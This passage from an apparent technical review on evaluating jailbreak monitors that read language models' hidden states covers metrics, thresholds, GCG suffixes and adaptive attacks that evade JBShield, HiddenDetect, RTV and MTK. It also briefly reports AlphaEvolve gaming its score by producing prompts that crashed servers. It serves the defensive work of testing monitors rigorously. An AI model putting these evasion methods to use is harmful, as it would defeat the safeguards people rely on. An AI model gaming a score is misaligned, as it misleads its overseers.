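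This metric averages the detection rate over false-positive rates, giving the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. In ordinary AUROC, false-positive rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the horizontal axis.

Two hypothetical detectors illustrate the difference. Detector A, described above, scores every attack just below the top 5% of harmless prompts. Detector B catches 70% of attacks without any false alarms but ranks the other 30% no better than chance.

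| | AUROC | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Detector B | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Detector B is the better monitor for a service that can accept a 1% false-positive rate, and only log-space AUROC ranks it first. But log-space AUROC ignores false-positive rates below 0.1%, so a detector that catches nothing at the 0.05% rate in the first example could still score 1. If an evaluator pools all attacks, the score can also hide a family of attacks that the detector misses. Like any measure that doesn't use a threshold, it can't show that a threshold was set on the wrong prompts. Evaluators can use it to compare versions of a monitor during development, but the final test has to use the monitor's actual threshold.

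### Changing the reference data

The choice of prompts can affect a detector's scores as well as its threshold. MTK's scores depend on 1,600 reference prompts, and Tehabsim and colleagues redrew these while keeping the test prompts the same. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the draw, while the average AUROC hardly changed. They also compared each model's published random seed, which also determines the reference prompts, with a series of about 50 seeds. The published seed had the highest average AUROC for three of the models and the second highest for Llama-2. They do not speculate about why, but a result from a single draw is clearly not enough.

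To test whether the content of the reference set causes these differences, they replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts. In one version, the replacements resembled SAA prompts but did not overlap with the test. In the control, the replacements were ordinary harmful prompts. They recalibrated the threshold to 5% each time. Each cell gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families.

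| Model | Original set | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |

On three models, examples of the missed attack made the monitor much better at detecting it. Detection of the other families was 6 to 7 percentage points lower than in the control on Llama-3 and Vicuna, with no such drop on Llama-2. On Mistral, the examples didn't help against SAA and ruined detection of nearly everything else.

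Three entries with formatting errors in the Llama-2 reference set often ranked close to SAA prompts, and replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC for SAA. These experiments concern MTK, and a linear probe may react differently to new training examples. But patching any monitor with examples of a new attack changes its scores, so the old threshold and detection rates no longer apply. The evaluator has to recalibrate the threshold on harmless traffic and test every attack family again, including those the monitor caught before.

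## Run known jailbreaks, including GCG suffixes

Once evaluators have fixed the threshold, they can start by testing the monitor on published jailbreaks. These require no access to the monitor, and evaluators can run the same prompts against every new version. Attackers can copy them too, so a monitor that misses them isn't robust. But catching them all doesn't show that the monitor would catch other attacks.

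### Why the evidence is one-sided

For each request x, a static test tries only T(x), a small part of the set A(x) of prompts an attacker could send in its place. The minimum over the smaller set can't be lower, so

E[min m(x′) over T(x)] ≥ E[min m(x′) over A(x)].

The left side is the share of requests for which every tested version raises an alarm. It is an upper bound on the robust detection rate, and testing more jailbreaks can only reduce it. The test can't give a lower bound, because an untested prompt might still evade the monitor.

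Evaluators usually report the average miss rate over all prompts, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose they apply 40 jailbreaks to each of 100 requests, and the monitor misses 100 of the 4,000 prompts, or 2.5%. An attacker who tries all 40 jailbreaks gets past the monitor on 3% of requests if the misses are concentrated on three requests, but on every request if each has one miss. Evaluators should therefore report the share of requests with at least one miss alongside the average.

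Evaluators should also check which jailbreaks still work on the model. Developers often train newer models against published jailbreaks, so these models now refuse many prompts in old collections. A probe that has learned to detect refusal would catch those failed attacks and miss the ones that succeed, but its detection rate on the whole collection could still be high.

### What a GCG suffix tests

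Ordinary GCG looks for a suffix δ that minimises

L(δ) = −log p(t | x + δ),

where p is the model's probability of answering the request x and the suffix with an agreeable opening t, such as "Sure, here is". The monitor's score does not appear in this formula, so nothing in the search favors suffixes that evade the monitor.

Suppose 1% of the suffixes that make a model comply also evade its monitor. If GCG returns one of these working suffixes at random for each request, the monitor will catch 99% of the attacks. But an attacker who collects 300 working suffixes for one request and can check each against the monitor has a 95% chance of finding one that evades it (1 − 0.99^300, assuming the suffixes are independent). Including the monitor's score in the search could make finding one much faster.

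Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found this kind of gap in a text classifier, a DeBERTa language model fine-tuned to detect harmful prompts. Template jailbreaks got past it only 1% of the time. When a language model rewrote prompts up to 20 times using the classifier's score as feedback, it succeeded on 1 of 30. But GCG suffixes optimised against the classifier's own score got 47 of 100 prompts past it. An evaluator who ran only the templates would have reported 99% detection. However, these suffixes only had to fool the classifier, not also make a chatbot comply.

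The result of a suffix test also depends on how the monitor combines token scores. Each hidden state encodes only its own token and the tokens before it, so a suffix can't change the hidden states of the request before it. If the monitor takes the highest score over all tokens or windows, a suffix can raise the maximum but can't lower it below the highest score within the request. So if the request's own tokens are enough to trigger a flag, the monitor will flag the request with any suffix, even one chosen to evade it. A request flagged only because of the formatting tokens after the user's message can still evade the monitor, because those tokens come after the suffix and their hidden states can change.

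A monitor that uses the mean doesn't have this protection. If a 20-token request scores +2 per token and a 20-token suffix scores −3 per token, the mean falls from +2 to −0.5. A monitor that reads only the last token is also vulnerable, because the hidden state it reads comes after the suffix. A monitor that uses the maximum is almost guaranteed to pass a suffix test, but passing doesn't show whether it can detect attacks that reword the request or put text in front of it.

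### Known jailbreaks against the Gemini probes

In the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, probes with similar accuracy responded differently to known jailbreaks. The probes were trained to detect cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of the training prompts were jailbreaks. The listed training data consist of 1,928 short harmful requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts on other subjects and 41 harmful multi-turn conversations. An overview of the datasets also includes harmless cybersecurity questions in the training data, but the list doesn't give their number.

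To set the thresholds, the team used a validation set of other short attacks and ordinary harmless prompts. They chose the threshold that minimised

(50f + 5q) / 55,

where f is the false-positive rate on the harmless prompts and q is the share of attacks missed. One extra percentage point of false alarms therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The harmless prompts used for validation had nothing to do with coding, while those in the test set all did, so the thresholds also had to work on a different kind of traffic.

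The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Besides the designs described earlier, they tested MultiMax, which uses several learned vectors, called heads, to score every token. It takes the highest score from each head and adds them up:

f_MultiMax = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j),

where v_h is the vector for head h and y_j is the hidden state of token j after a small neural network has processed it. Two further designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and builds on the versions that score best.

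Kramár and colleagues made the jailbreak test set by applying publicly available text transformations to the harmful test prompts. One example they give is appending a suffix, as in the original GCG paper. This describes a fixed edit to the text, not a new search against Gemini for each request, so the results don't show how the probes would perform against suffixes optimised on Gemini.

The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts missed and the percentage of ordinary harmless prompts flagged. The rewrites, explained below, present the same requests as stories.

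| Classifier | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewrites missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 1.05 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37 | 2.95 | 14.15 | 1.01 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 0.3 |
| Selected probe | 8.58 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 0.7 |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 9.28 | 42.28 | 28.07 | 0.2 |
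| AlphaEvolve, final design | 9.74 | 11.28 | 27.61 | 0.1 |
| Attention probe, MultiMax rule in use | 8.35 | 0.8 | 3.94 | 1.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.58 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 0.3 |

Known jailbreaks raised the miss rate of the linear probe with the mean from 13.69% to 70.48%. The linear probe with the moving average was trained in the same way but missed only 2.95% of them. Most of the jailbreaks evidently left a detectable signal in the hidden states, which the mean diluted. The moving average still has the false-alarm problem described earlier.

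The selected probe, which takes the maximum over ten-token windows, missed jailbreaks less often than it missed plain attacks. This fits the argument above that added text can't lower a maximum, though Kramár and colleagues don't test that explanation. An evaluator who ran only the known jailbreaks would have reported a detection rate of 97.6% and overlooked the probe's weakness against rewrites.

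Results on plain attacks poorly predicted results on jailbreaks. The attention probe, the selected probe and the two AlphaEvolve designs missed between 8.6% and 10% of plain attacks, but between 2.4% and 42% of jailbreaks. AlphaEvolve's early design is a MultiMax probe that multiplies each head's maximum by a learned weight and adds the results. If some weights are negative, text that raises a head's maximum can lower the total score. That could explain why this design missed 42% of jailbreaks, but the study doesn't report testing it.

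Only one of the 16 classifiers in the study, the attention probe switched to the MultiMax rule after training, missed fewer than 1% of the known jailbreaks. It also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues conclude that classifiers in this domain are far from adversarially robust.

The miss rates also depend heavily on the threshold. An earlier version of the team's rule gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The probe it selected flagged only 0.21% of ordinary prompts but missed 7.67% of jailbreaks and 69.61% of rewrites.

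The study lists 17,108 jailbreak prompts for testing, so a miss rate of 2.41% would mean about 412 missed prompts. It doesn't show whether these were a few requests that got through in many versions or several hundred that got through once each. It also doesn't break down the results by jailbreak or report how often Gemini answered the jailbroken prompts. The 2.41% therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker who tries every jailbreak would succeed, or how often a prompt both evades the monitor and gets an answer from Gemini.

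### How adaptive was the "adaptive" set?

Kramár and colleagues call the set of rewrites "adaptive red teaming". To make it, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each short attack into a narrative that contained the harmful request. The selected probe's miss rates correspond to 37 of 431 plain attacks and 183 of 431 rewrites. (The paper lists 918 plain attacks for testing, but the published rates don't fit that number.)

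In the first, adaptive version of the procedure, an attacker model had ten turns to rewrite each request. After each turn, it received feedback on whether the prompt had passed the monitor and whether the target model had given a harmful answer. The team ran this 20 times on each of 100 requests and compared the results with the success rate expected from ten independent repeats of the first turn. For example, if 4 of the 20 first turns succeed, ten independent repeats would have an 89% chance of at least one success. On average, the attacker with feedback did worse than this baseline, so the team dropped the feedback and used only one turn. This doesn't show that adapting to a monitor is useless, since the attacker model may have used the feedback poorly.

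The team then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker model's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single turn from 20% to 26%. To count as a success, an attack had to pass the monitor and obtain an answer at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. In early runs, AlphaEvolve raised its score by producing extremely long prompts that crashed the servers, because the scoring rule counted a missing answer as a success. The team changed the rule to count these cases as failures.

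The final instructions were therefore tuned partly to evade a monitor, but Kramár and colleagues don't say which one. They tested all 16 classifiers on the same kind of rewrite and report no separate search against the selected probe. For that probe, the rewrites are much closer to a static test than a reader would expect from the word "adaptive". An attacker who knew the probe could use the same rewrites and then look for better ones, so such an attacker could evade it at least 42.46% of the time on these requests.

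When a result is labeled "adaptive", it matters which monitor gave the attacker feedback and whether the researchers repeated the search for each monitor tested. If they tuned the attack on only one monitor, the comparison is unfair to that monitor, and the others may look more robust than they are.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They cite Nasr and colleagues for the wider claim that preventing such attacks is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The 2.41% miss rate on known jailbreaks is not evidence against either claim.

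### Suffixes made for another detector

Some evaluators test a monitor with suffixes optimised against a different detector, which can fail simply because they weren't optimised for the monitor under test. Leong collected 22 suffixes that had got harmful prompts past the DeBERTa classifier and gave the same prompts to Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta. DeBERTa's scores were about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, excluding four long prompts whose suffixes the software had cut off. Llama Guard's scores averaged 0.78, with 18 of the 22 above 0.5.

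Leong compared Llama Guard's scores on the prompts with suffixes to its mean score of 0.05 on harmless reference prompts, and concluded that the suffixes made the prompts look more dangerous. Measuring the suffixes' effect would require scores for the same harmful prompts without them. Another test used 50 suffixes that had beaten DeBERTa. Some lowered Llama Guard's score, for example from about 0.99 to 0.81, but none pushed it below 0.5. With only 50 attempts, the true rate of successful transfer could be as high as 7%.

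Leaving out the baseline can also make transfer look more common than it is. Leong scored ten successful attack prompts with four training checkpoints of a larger DeBERTa classifier. In 14 of the 40 cases, the score with the suffix was below 0.5, which suggests a transfer rate of 35%. However, 12 of those 14 were already below 0.5 without the suffix. Of the 28 cases that started above 0.5, the suffix moved only two (7%) below it.

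Average scores can hide successful transfers. When 20 large language models were prompted to rate the danger of 49 harmful prompts, the DeBERTa suffixes changed most models' average scores very little. But the score fell from 0.5 or higher to below 0.5 in 59 of the 980 combinations of prompt and model, including on eight models for a single prompt.

A good suffix test scores each request on its own, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix shows how much of the change comes from adding any text. In Leong's experiments, an alarm that goes off when DeBERTa and Llama Guard disagree was triggered by 75.5% of the successful GCG prompts, but by only 12.2% of the same requests with random suffixes. Optimising the suffix affected the targeted classifier in a way that adding random text did not.

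These samples are small, and none of the detectors is a hidden-state monitor. Aremu and colleagues' substitute probes suggest that attacks may transfer much more often between probes on the same language model. Even among text classifiers, failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness. When Leong optimised suffixes against two versions of DeBERTa together, 6 of the 13 prompts that both versions had originally flagged evaded both.

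### What "over 94%" measured for Sentinel

Liu, He and colleagues report in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* that their hidden-state monitor, Sentinel, "maintains over 94% detection accuracy under adversarial attacks". Sentinel joins the last token's hidden states from five to eight layers and passes them to a small neural network. They trained it on 1,000 captions of explicit images and 1,000 descriptions of pleasant home life.

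The 94% figure appears in the abstract and introduction, but none of the tables shows which test produced it. The closest match is SneakyPrompt, a set of 200 harmful prompts in which a program replaced sensitive words with innocent ones. On this set, Sentinel's accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 96.3% across six language models. Its average accuracy over four test sets was lower, between 90.5% and 93.7%, and it detected 91.2% of a separate set of jailbreaks. The prompts in all these sets were fixed. SneakyPrompt was designed to attack image generators, so its prompts weren't optimised against these language models or Sentinel.

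Accuracy also overstates detection because it includes harmless prompts. On Qwen3-4B, Sentinel had 93.2% accuracy on SneakyPrompt because it classified every harmless prompt correctly, but it missed 17% of the attacks. Its AUROC rounded to 1.000, so the misses were partly due to the threshold.

On Labelled, another of the four sets, which contains toxic and neutral texts, Sentinel's accuracy was about 84% on every model. The published precision and detection rates imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have been just as accurate. They also imply that Sentinel flagged more than 90% of the neutral texts on each model. It was trained to separate explicit captions from scenes of home life, and apparently had not learned to recognise harmless text in general.

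In their introduction, Liu and colleagues also say the 94% holds under "white-box adaptive prompting", but their attack results contradict this. They used a GCG-style search for suffixes that lower the monitor's score. Against a version of Sentinel that read a single layer, the search succeeded every time, after an average of 13.1 steps. Reading several layers made evasion harder, but the search still succeeded against the full monitor in up to 58% of cases, whereas 94% detection would mean missing only 6%.

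The 58% measures how often prompts evaded detection. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of those prompts also obtained harmful answers. They also tried a version of the attack that had to keep the hidden states close to those of a request the model refuses. It consistently failed, and they present this as evidence that white-box attacks on Sentinel are effectively infeasible. But the added requirement makes the attack harder, and a real attacker could drop it and use the version that evaded detection in up to 58% of cases.

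## Test against attackers who take the monitor into account

In an adaptive test, the attacker tries to evade the monitor under test, using whatever knowledge the robustness claim assumes attackers have. The people who made the published jailbreaks were not trying to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Derya and Sunar broke one hidden-state monitor and built another. They call adaptive tests a prerequisite for credible claims about language model safety, and credit the method to Tramèr and colleagues.

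### Count both conditions on the same attempt

The joint success rate counts an attempt only if the model gives a harmful answer and the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts, of which 60 obtain a harmful answer and 70 raise no alarm.

| | No alarm | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| No harmful answer | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

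The joint success rate is 35%. Multiplying the two overall rates (0.60 × 0.70) gives 42%, which is too high because it assumes that the monitor flags successful and failed attacks equally often. Here it flagged 25 of the 60 attempts that worked (41.7%) but only 5 of the 40 that failed (12.5%).

The error can also go the other way. If all 30 alarms had been for attempts that the model refused, the totals would be the same but the joint success rate would be 60%. A probe that has learned to detect refusal could produce this result.

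To fill in the table, the evaluator has to let the model finish its answer even after an alarm, and record both outcomes for each attempt. If a paper gives only the totals, a reader can still calculate limits. With a as the share of attempts that obtain harm and u as the share that raise no alarm,

max(0, a + u − 1) ≤ joint success rate ≤ min(a, u).

In the example, the limits are 30% and 60%.

### How four monitors score a prompt

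JBShield, HiddenDetect, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) all use the hidden states a model produces for a prompt, but they detect different signals.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, look for two signals, which they call the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept. To find the toxic concept, they pair harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtract one hidden state from the other, and take the direction that accounts for most of the differences. They find the jailbreak concept in the same way from pairs of jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. A new prompt gets two scores:

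s_t = cos(h − m_b, v_t) and s_j = cos(h′ − m_h, v_j).

Here h and h′ are the last token's hidden states at two chosen layers. The average hidden state of harmless prompts at the first layer is m_b, and the average for harmful prompts at the second is m_h. The vectors v_t and v_j are the toxic and jailbreak directions. JBShield raises an alarm only if both scores reach their thresholds, so a plain harmful request should pass, and JBShield relies on the model to refuse it.

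Requiring both scores to be high reduces false alarms. If each score alone flagged 5% of harmless prompts and the two were independent, only 0.25% would trigger both. But an attacker then has to lower only one score to avoid detection. JBShield detected known jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 95% across five models and nine attacks, using 30 jailbreak prompts for calibration. Derya and Sunar point out that JBShield calibrates the jailbreak direction separately for each family of attacks, so the defender has to know which family to expect.

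HiddenDetect measures how close the model is to refusing. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, designed it for models that accept images as well as text. At each layer, it multiplies the last token's hidden state h_l by W, the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then compares the result with a refusal vector r, which is 1 for tokens such as "sorry" and "unable" and 0 for all others:

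F_l = cos(W h_l, r).

The monitor's score is the area under the curve of F_l over a range of layers that separated safe from unsafe examples well. If four neighboring layers have values of 0.02, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04, the area is 0.04 + 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.17. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold.

HiddenDetect, like any monitor that detects refusal, tends to give a lower score when a jailbreak suppresses refusal. Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weaker and peaked in later layers for jailbreaks than for direct versions of the same requests. HiddenDetect still ranked known attacks above safe prompts fairly well, with average AUROCs from 0.826 to 0.922 on three vision-language models.

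Derya and Sunar also use refusal in RTV, but they treat any unusual pattern as suspicious. For the last five tokens at each of three layers, RTV computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state and that layer's refusal direction, which is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. This gives a list f of 15 numbers, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint. RTV then measures the fingerprint's Mahalanobis distance from a group of reference prompts:

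d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where μ is the group's average fingerprint and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. With a single number, d is simply the distance from the average in standard deviations.

With several numbers, the distance also depends on whether they vary together as they usually do. Suppose two of them have a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by one standard deviation, the distance is 1.03. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, it is 4.47. An attack that looks harmless at one layer but not at another can therefore stand out even if neither value is extreme.

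RTV measures a prompt's distance from harmless prompts and from plain harmful prompts, and uses the smaller distance as its score. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds the 95th percentile for its 200 calibration prompts, none of which are jailbreaks. Like JBShield, it is meant to let plain harmful requests through so that the model can refuse them itself.

At every layer, MTK sorts its 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless, by their distance from the new prompt, without using a refusal or toxic direction. It then averages the list positions of the ten nearest harmless references. If the ten nearest references are all harmless, the average is 5.5, the lowest possible. If 20 harmful references come first, followed by ten harmless ones, it is 25.5.

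The result is one number per layer. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who developed MTK, a jailbreak tends to be close to harmful references at some layers and closer to harmless ones at others. MTK detects this pattern with an isolation forest trained only on harmless prompts. An isolation forest repeatedly splits data at random and rates a point as unusual if few splits are needed to separate it from the rest.

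### What adaptive attacks achieved

The table gives the reported success rates of adaptive attacks on the four monitors.

| Monitor | Model | Who ran the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Llama-3-8B | JBShield's developers | 0% |
| JBShield | Llama-3-8B | RTV's developers | 46.2% |
| HiddenDetect | Llama-2-7B | MTK's developers | 78% |
| HiddenDetect | Vicuna-7B | MTK's developers | 90% |
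| MTK | Llama-2-7B | MTK's developers | 17% |
| MTK | Vicuna-7B | MTK's developers | 13% |
| RTV | Llama-3-8B | RTV's developers | 7% |

The 46.2% for JBShield is an average over five versions of the attack, whose success rates ranged from 40.6% to 53.4%. Derya and Sunar counted an attempt as successful only if it met both conditions, but left out attempts for which the search produced no candidate prompt. Including those gives 214 successes in 500 attempts, or 42.8%. In nearly every candidate, the jailbreak score was above its threshold but the toxic score was below, so the rule, which requires both scores to be above their thresholds, raised no alarm.

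Recalibrating JBShield didn't fix this. Derya and Sunar repeated the attack against versions calibrated with 10 to 50 examples of each kind, and between 43.6% and 64.1% of candidates succeeded. JBShield has a second component that changes the model's hidden states when it detects either concept, to steer the model towards a safe answer. With that component active, the five versions of the attack still succeeded on 23.5% to 30.7% of candidates.

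Zhang, Zhao and colleagues calculated the joint success rates for HiddenDetect and MTK by multiplying the two separate rates, the method that gave 42% instead of 35% in the example. This makes little difference for HiddenDetect. On Llama-2, 81% of attacks obtained a harmful answer and 96% raised no alarm, so the joint rate must be between 77% and 81%. On Vicuna, no attack raised an alarm, so the joint rate equals the 90% of attacks that obtained a harmful answer. HiddenDetect did worse than a random alarm on Llama-2, where it flagged 9% of harmless prompts but 4% of attacks.

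For MTK, multiplying the two rates gives a much less certain result. On Llama-2, 72% of attacks obtained harmful output and 24% raised no alarm, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. On Vicuna, it could be between 3% and 15%. Multiplying would be correct if the detection rate covered only successful attacks, but it must include failed ones, because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report 100% detection in six settings where no attack worked.

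They also tested MTK on Llama-2 with three attacks in nine settings each, and state that the joint rate never exceeded 19%. But in one setting, 38% of prompts obtained harmful responses and 48% raised no alarm, figures that allow a joint rate of up to 38%. For the main comparison, they chose one of the three attacks and reported the setting in which it obtained harmful responses most often, whether or not MTK flagged the prompts. They calculated higher joint rates for three other settings across the three attacks. A real attacker could also try several settings on the same request, so the share of requests with at least one success may be higher than any single setting's rate.

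Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds for their comparison of monitors on 200 Dolly prompts. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the same practice made MTK's detection of known jailbreaks look too good. A threshold set on real users' prompts might let more of the adaptive attacks through as well.

RTV's 7% comes from directly counting the prompts, out of 100, on which both conditions were met, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. The attack on RTV averaged 515 search steps, about the same as the 500 that Nasr and colleagues give for a standard GCG run, so the computation needed is unlikely to stop an attacker who can run GCG at all. Derya and Sunar emphasise that this is 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield took, but that attack was unusually quick, averaging 40 steps.

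### Why outside tests matter

All the low rates in the table come from developers testing their own monitors, while all the high ones come from outsiders. The monitors differ, so this doesn't prove that self-testing caused the difference. JBShield is the only one of the four with results from both groups, and its rate was 0% in its developers' tests and 46.2% in the outsiders' tests.

Derya and Sunar's work on JBShield shows how developers can report a low attack success rate in good faith. Standard GCG did not produce suffixes that evaded JBShield, and their first modified attack succeeded on 1% to 6% of candidates, depending on the version. If they had been JBShield's developers, they could have reported an adaptive test at that point and called the monitor robust. They continued because they were trying to break it, and a later attack on the same monitor reached 53.4%.

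Their other attempts also show why an evaluator needs to check both that an attack evades the monitor and that it obtains a harmful answer. In one test, none of 94 candidates raised an alarm, but only 47 obtained a harmful answer, so counting evasions alone would have doubled the apparent success rate.

Derya and Sunar could not determine why JBShield's developers had measured 0%, because the JBShield paper doesn't describe its adaptive attack in detail and they found no public code for it. They also cite a similar case. Schwinn and Geisler broke Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains the model's hidden states, on 100% of prompts with only three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation. However, their attack altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which a user who can only type text cannot do.

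Both outside teams that broke a rival's monitor had an incentive to do so, because they were presenting a new monitor and a weak rival makes it look better. But a successful attack is easier to verify than a failed one. Anyone with the model, the monitor and the successful prompts can rerun them and judge the answers. A failed search shows only that one team didn't find a prompt. Outside replication is therefore most valuable for low attack success rates, including the 7% for RTV. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on a single model and leave attacks on the model's internal representation of the prompt to future work.

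### Was the attack strong enough?

A low joint success rate can mean that the monitor is robust or that the attack was weak. Evaluators can run several checks to determine which.

Testers should first check that the attack works when the alarms are ignored. The joint success rate can't be higher than the share of attempts that get harmful answers, so an attack that rarely gets them will make any monitor look good. One of the three attacks on MTK got harmful answers from at most 5% of prompts in seven of its nine settings. The joint rate in those settings was close to zero, but it would have been just as low with no monitor. MTK also flagged every prompt in those settings, which raised its reported average detection rate from 80% to 85%.

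Testers can check an evasion attack by dropping the requirement that the model give a harmful answer. If the search still can't find a prompt that gets past the monitor, it may be too weak to test the monitor. Testers can also run the attack on a monitor with a known weakness. If it fails there too, the attack probably has a bug.

The second check is that more access or more effort doesn't lower the attacker's success rate. An attacker with white-box access can still use any weaker attack, so a white-box attack that does worse than an ordinary jailbreak is not the strongest one available. RTV's evaluation may fail this check. RTV missed 42% of 50 prompts from PAIR, although PAIR doesn't target RTV. That figure counts missed prompts, not harmful answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the white-box attack's 7% success rate. But if more than one in six of the missed prompts also produce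 harmful answers, PAIR does better than the white-box attack. RTV also missed 28% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of GCG prompts.

The same warning sign appeared in the Gemini study, where feedback did not help the attacker model, and in the tests of activation watermarking, where the adaptive AutoDAN attack did worse than the ordinary one.

Evaluators can account for the attacker's effort by plotting the joint success rate against the number of search steps or prompts. If the curve is still rising at the limit, a longer search would probably find more successes. Derya and Sunar stopped each search on RTV after 600 steps, and most reached that limit. The successful searches took 181 steps on average, which suggests that running the same attack for longer would add few successes, but is little evidence of how a different attack would perform. They also chose the attack's settings by trying five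 values on 20 prompts. The best value was at the end of the range, so a wider range might have contained a better one.

Finally, evaluators should explain why an attack failed. For RTV, Derya and Sunar report that about 95% of prompts overcame the model's refusal but few evaded the monitor. They argue that the two aims conflict because suppressing refusal and imitating a harmless fingerprint require opposite changes at one of the three layers. None of their 200 adaptive prompts evaded RTV without also obtaining a jailbreak response, so the results don't show how easily the search could evade RTV if it didn't also have to obtain harmful answers. Others could test the explanation by running that search. If evasion were still rare, the conflict could not be the whole explanation.

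The explanation for MTK's robustness is less developed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conjecture that their attacks could not remove the geometric differences between harmless prompts and jailbreaks. But MTK's ranks don't provide usable gradients, so the attacks had to optimise a substitute for its score, and they may have failed because the substitute was poor. Carlini and colleagues warn about defences that only make gradients useless, so evaluators should also try a search that doesn't need gradients.

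### Test harmless prompts in the same form

A high detection rate under attack can also be misleading. Adaptive attacks often have an unusual form, and a monitor may flag that form even when the request is harmless. Evaluators should therefore put harmless requests into the same form and measure how many the monitor flags. If it flags 95% of the attacks and 5% of these controls, it is responding to something besides the form, but if it flags 95% of both, it isn't distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in that form.

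*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* tests a probe that averages the hidden states of the first five tokens the model generates and stops the answer if the score is too high. In one adaptive test on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe stopped all 40 attacks, giving an attack success rate of 0%, but it also stopped every harmless request presented in the same form. The paper therefore describes the result as an artefact rather than detection. The usual false-positive rate did not reveal this problem, because the probe had produced no false alarms on 50 ordinary harmless prompts.

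These numbers only illustrate the control. According to a note in the paper's November 2026 version, errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, including the finding that monitors reading the end of the prompt miss attacks that supply the beginning of the answer. The note also says that the theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments.

A monitor that fails the control may still stop attacks, and a service might accept the false alarms if harmless requests almost never take the same form as the attack. Few ordinary users end a question with a string of random characters, but many write stories, set up role-plays or ask for translations. The evaluator should report the false-positive rate on the matched harmless prompts alongside the joint success rate, and estimate how common the attack's form is in the service's own traffic.

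## Red-team the complete system and state the uncertainty

An adaptive test of a monitor alone covers only one component of a service. An attacker also faces the model's refusals, often a second classifier, and the software that cuts off an answer after an alarm. Evaluators therefore have to attack the whole system as well. These attacks usually succeed so rarely that the uncertainty matters as much as the result. Anthropic has published results from each stage of testing, from static tests of probes to live attacks on a complete system.

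### From recorded attacks to live ones

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They used log-space AUROC to compare the probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. The moving-average probe did about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, while the probe that used the mean did worse than the smallest classifier. When the moving-average probe screened prompts for the largest classifier, it cut compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance.

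Some of these two-stage systems did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes more of the second's false alarms than its correct alarms. They warn that the gain may disappear if attackers can reliably make a prompt look harmless to the probe, because that prompt would never reach the stronger classifier. All the human attacks in their test had targeted other classifiers, and they wrote that adaptive testing would be required before deployment.

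In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported a static attack success rate of about 1.4% for a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Two features of the test may make the probe look better than it is. They cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test did not cover the very long prompts that defeated some of the Gemini probes. They also counted an alarm even if harmful text had already appeared, which they acknowledge may underestimate the attack success rate.

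The 1.4% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the attacks would succeed with no monitor. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured such a baseline in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. In a random sample of their red-teamers' prompts, only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to 14%, and adding classifiers for prompts and answers lowered it to 0.5%. A low success rate on recorded attacks can therefore be partly due to weak attacks.

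### The system the red-teamers attacked

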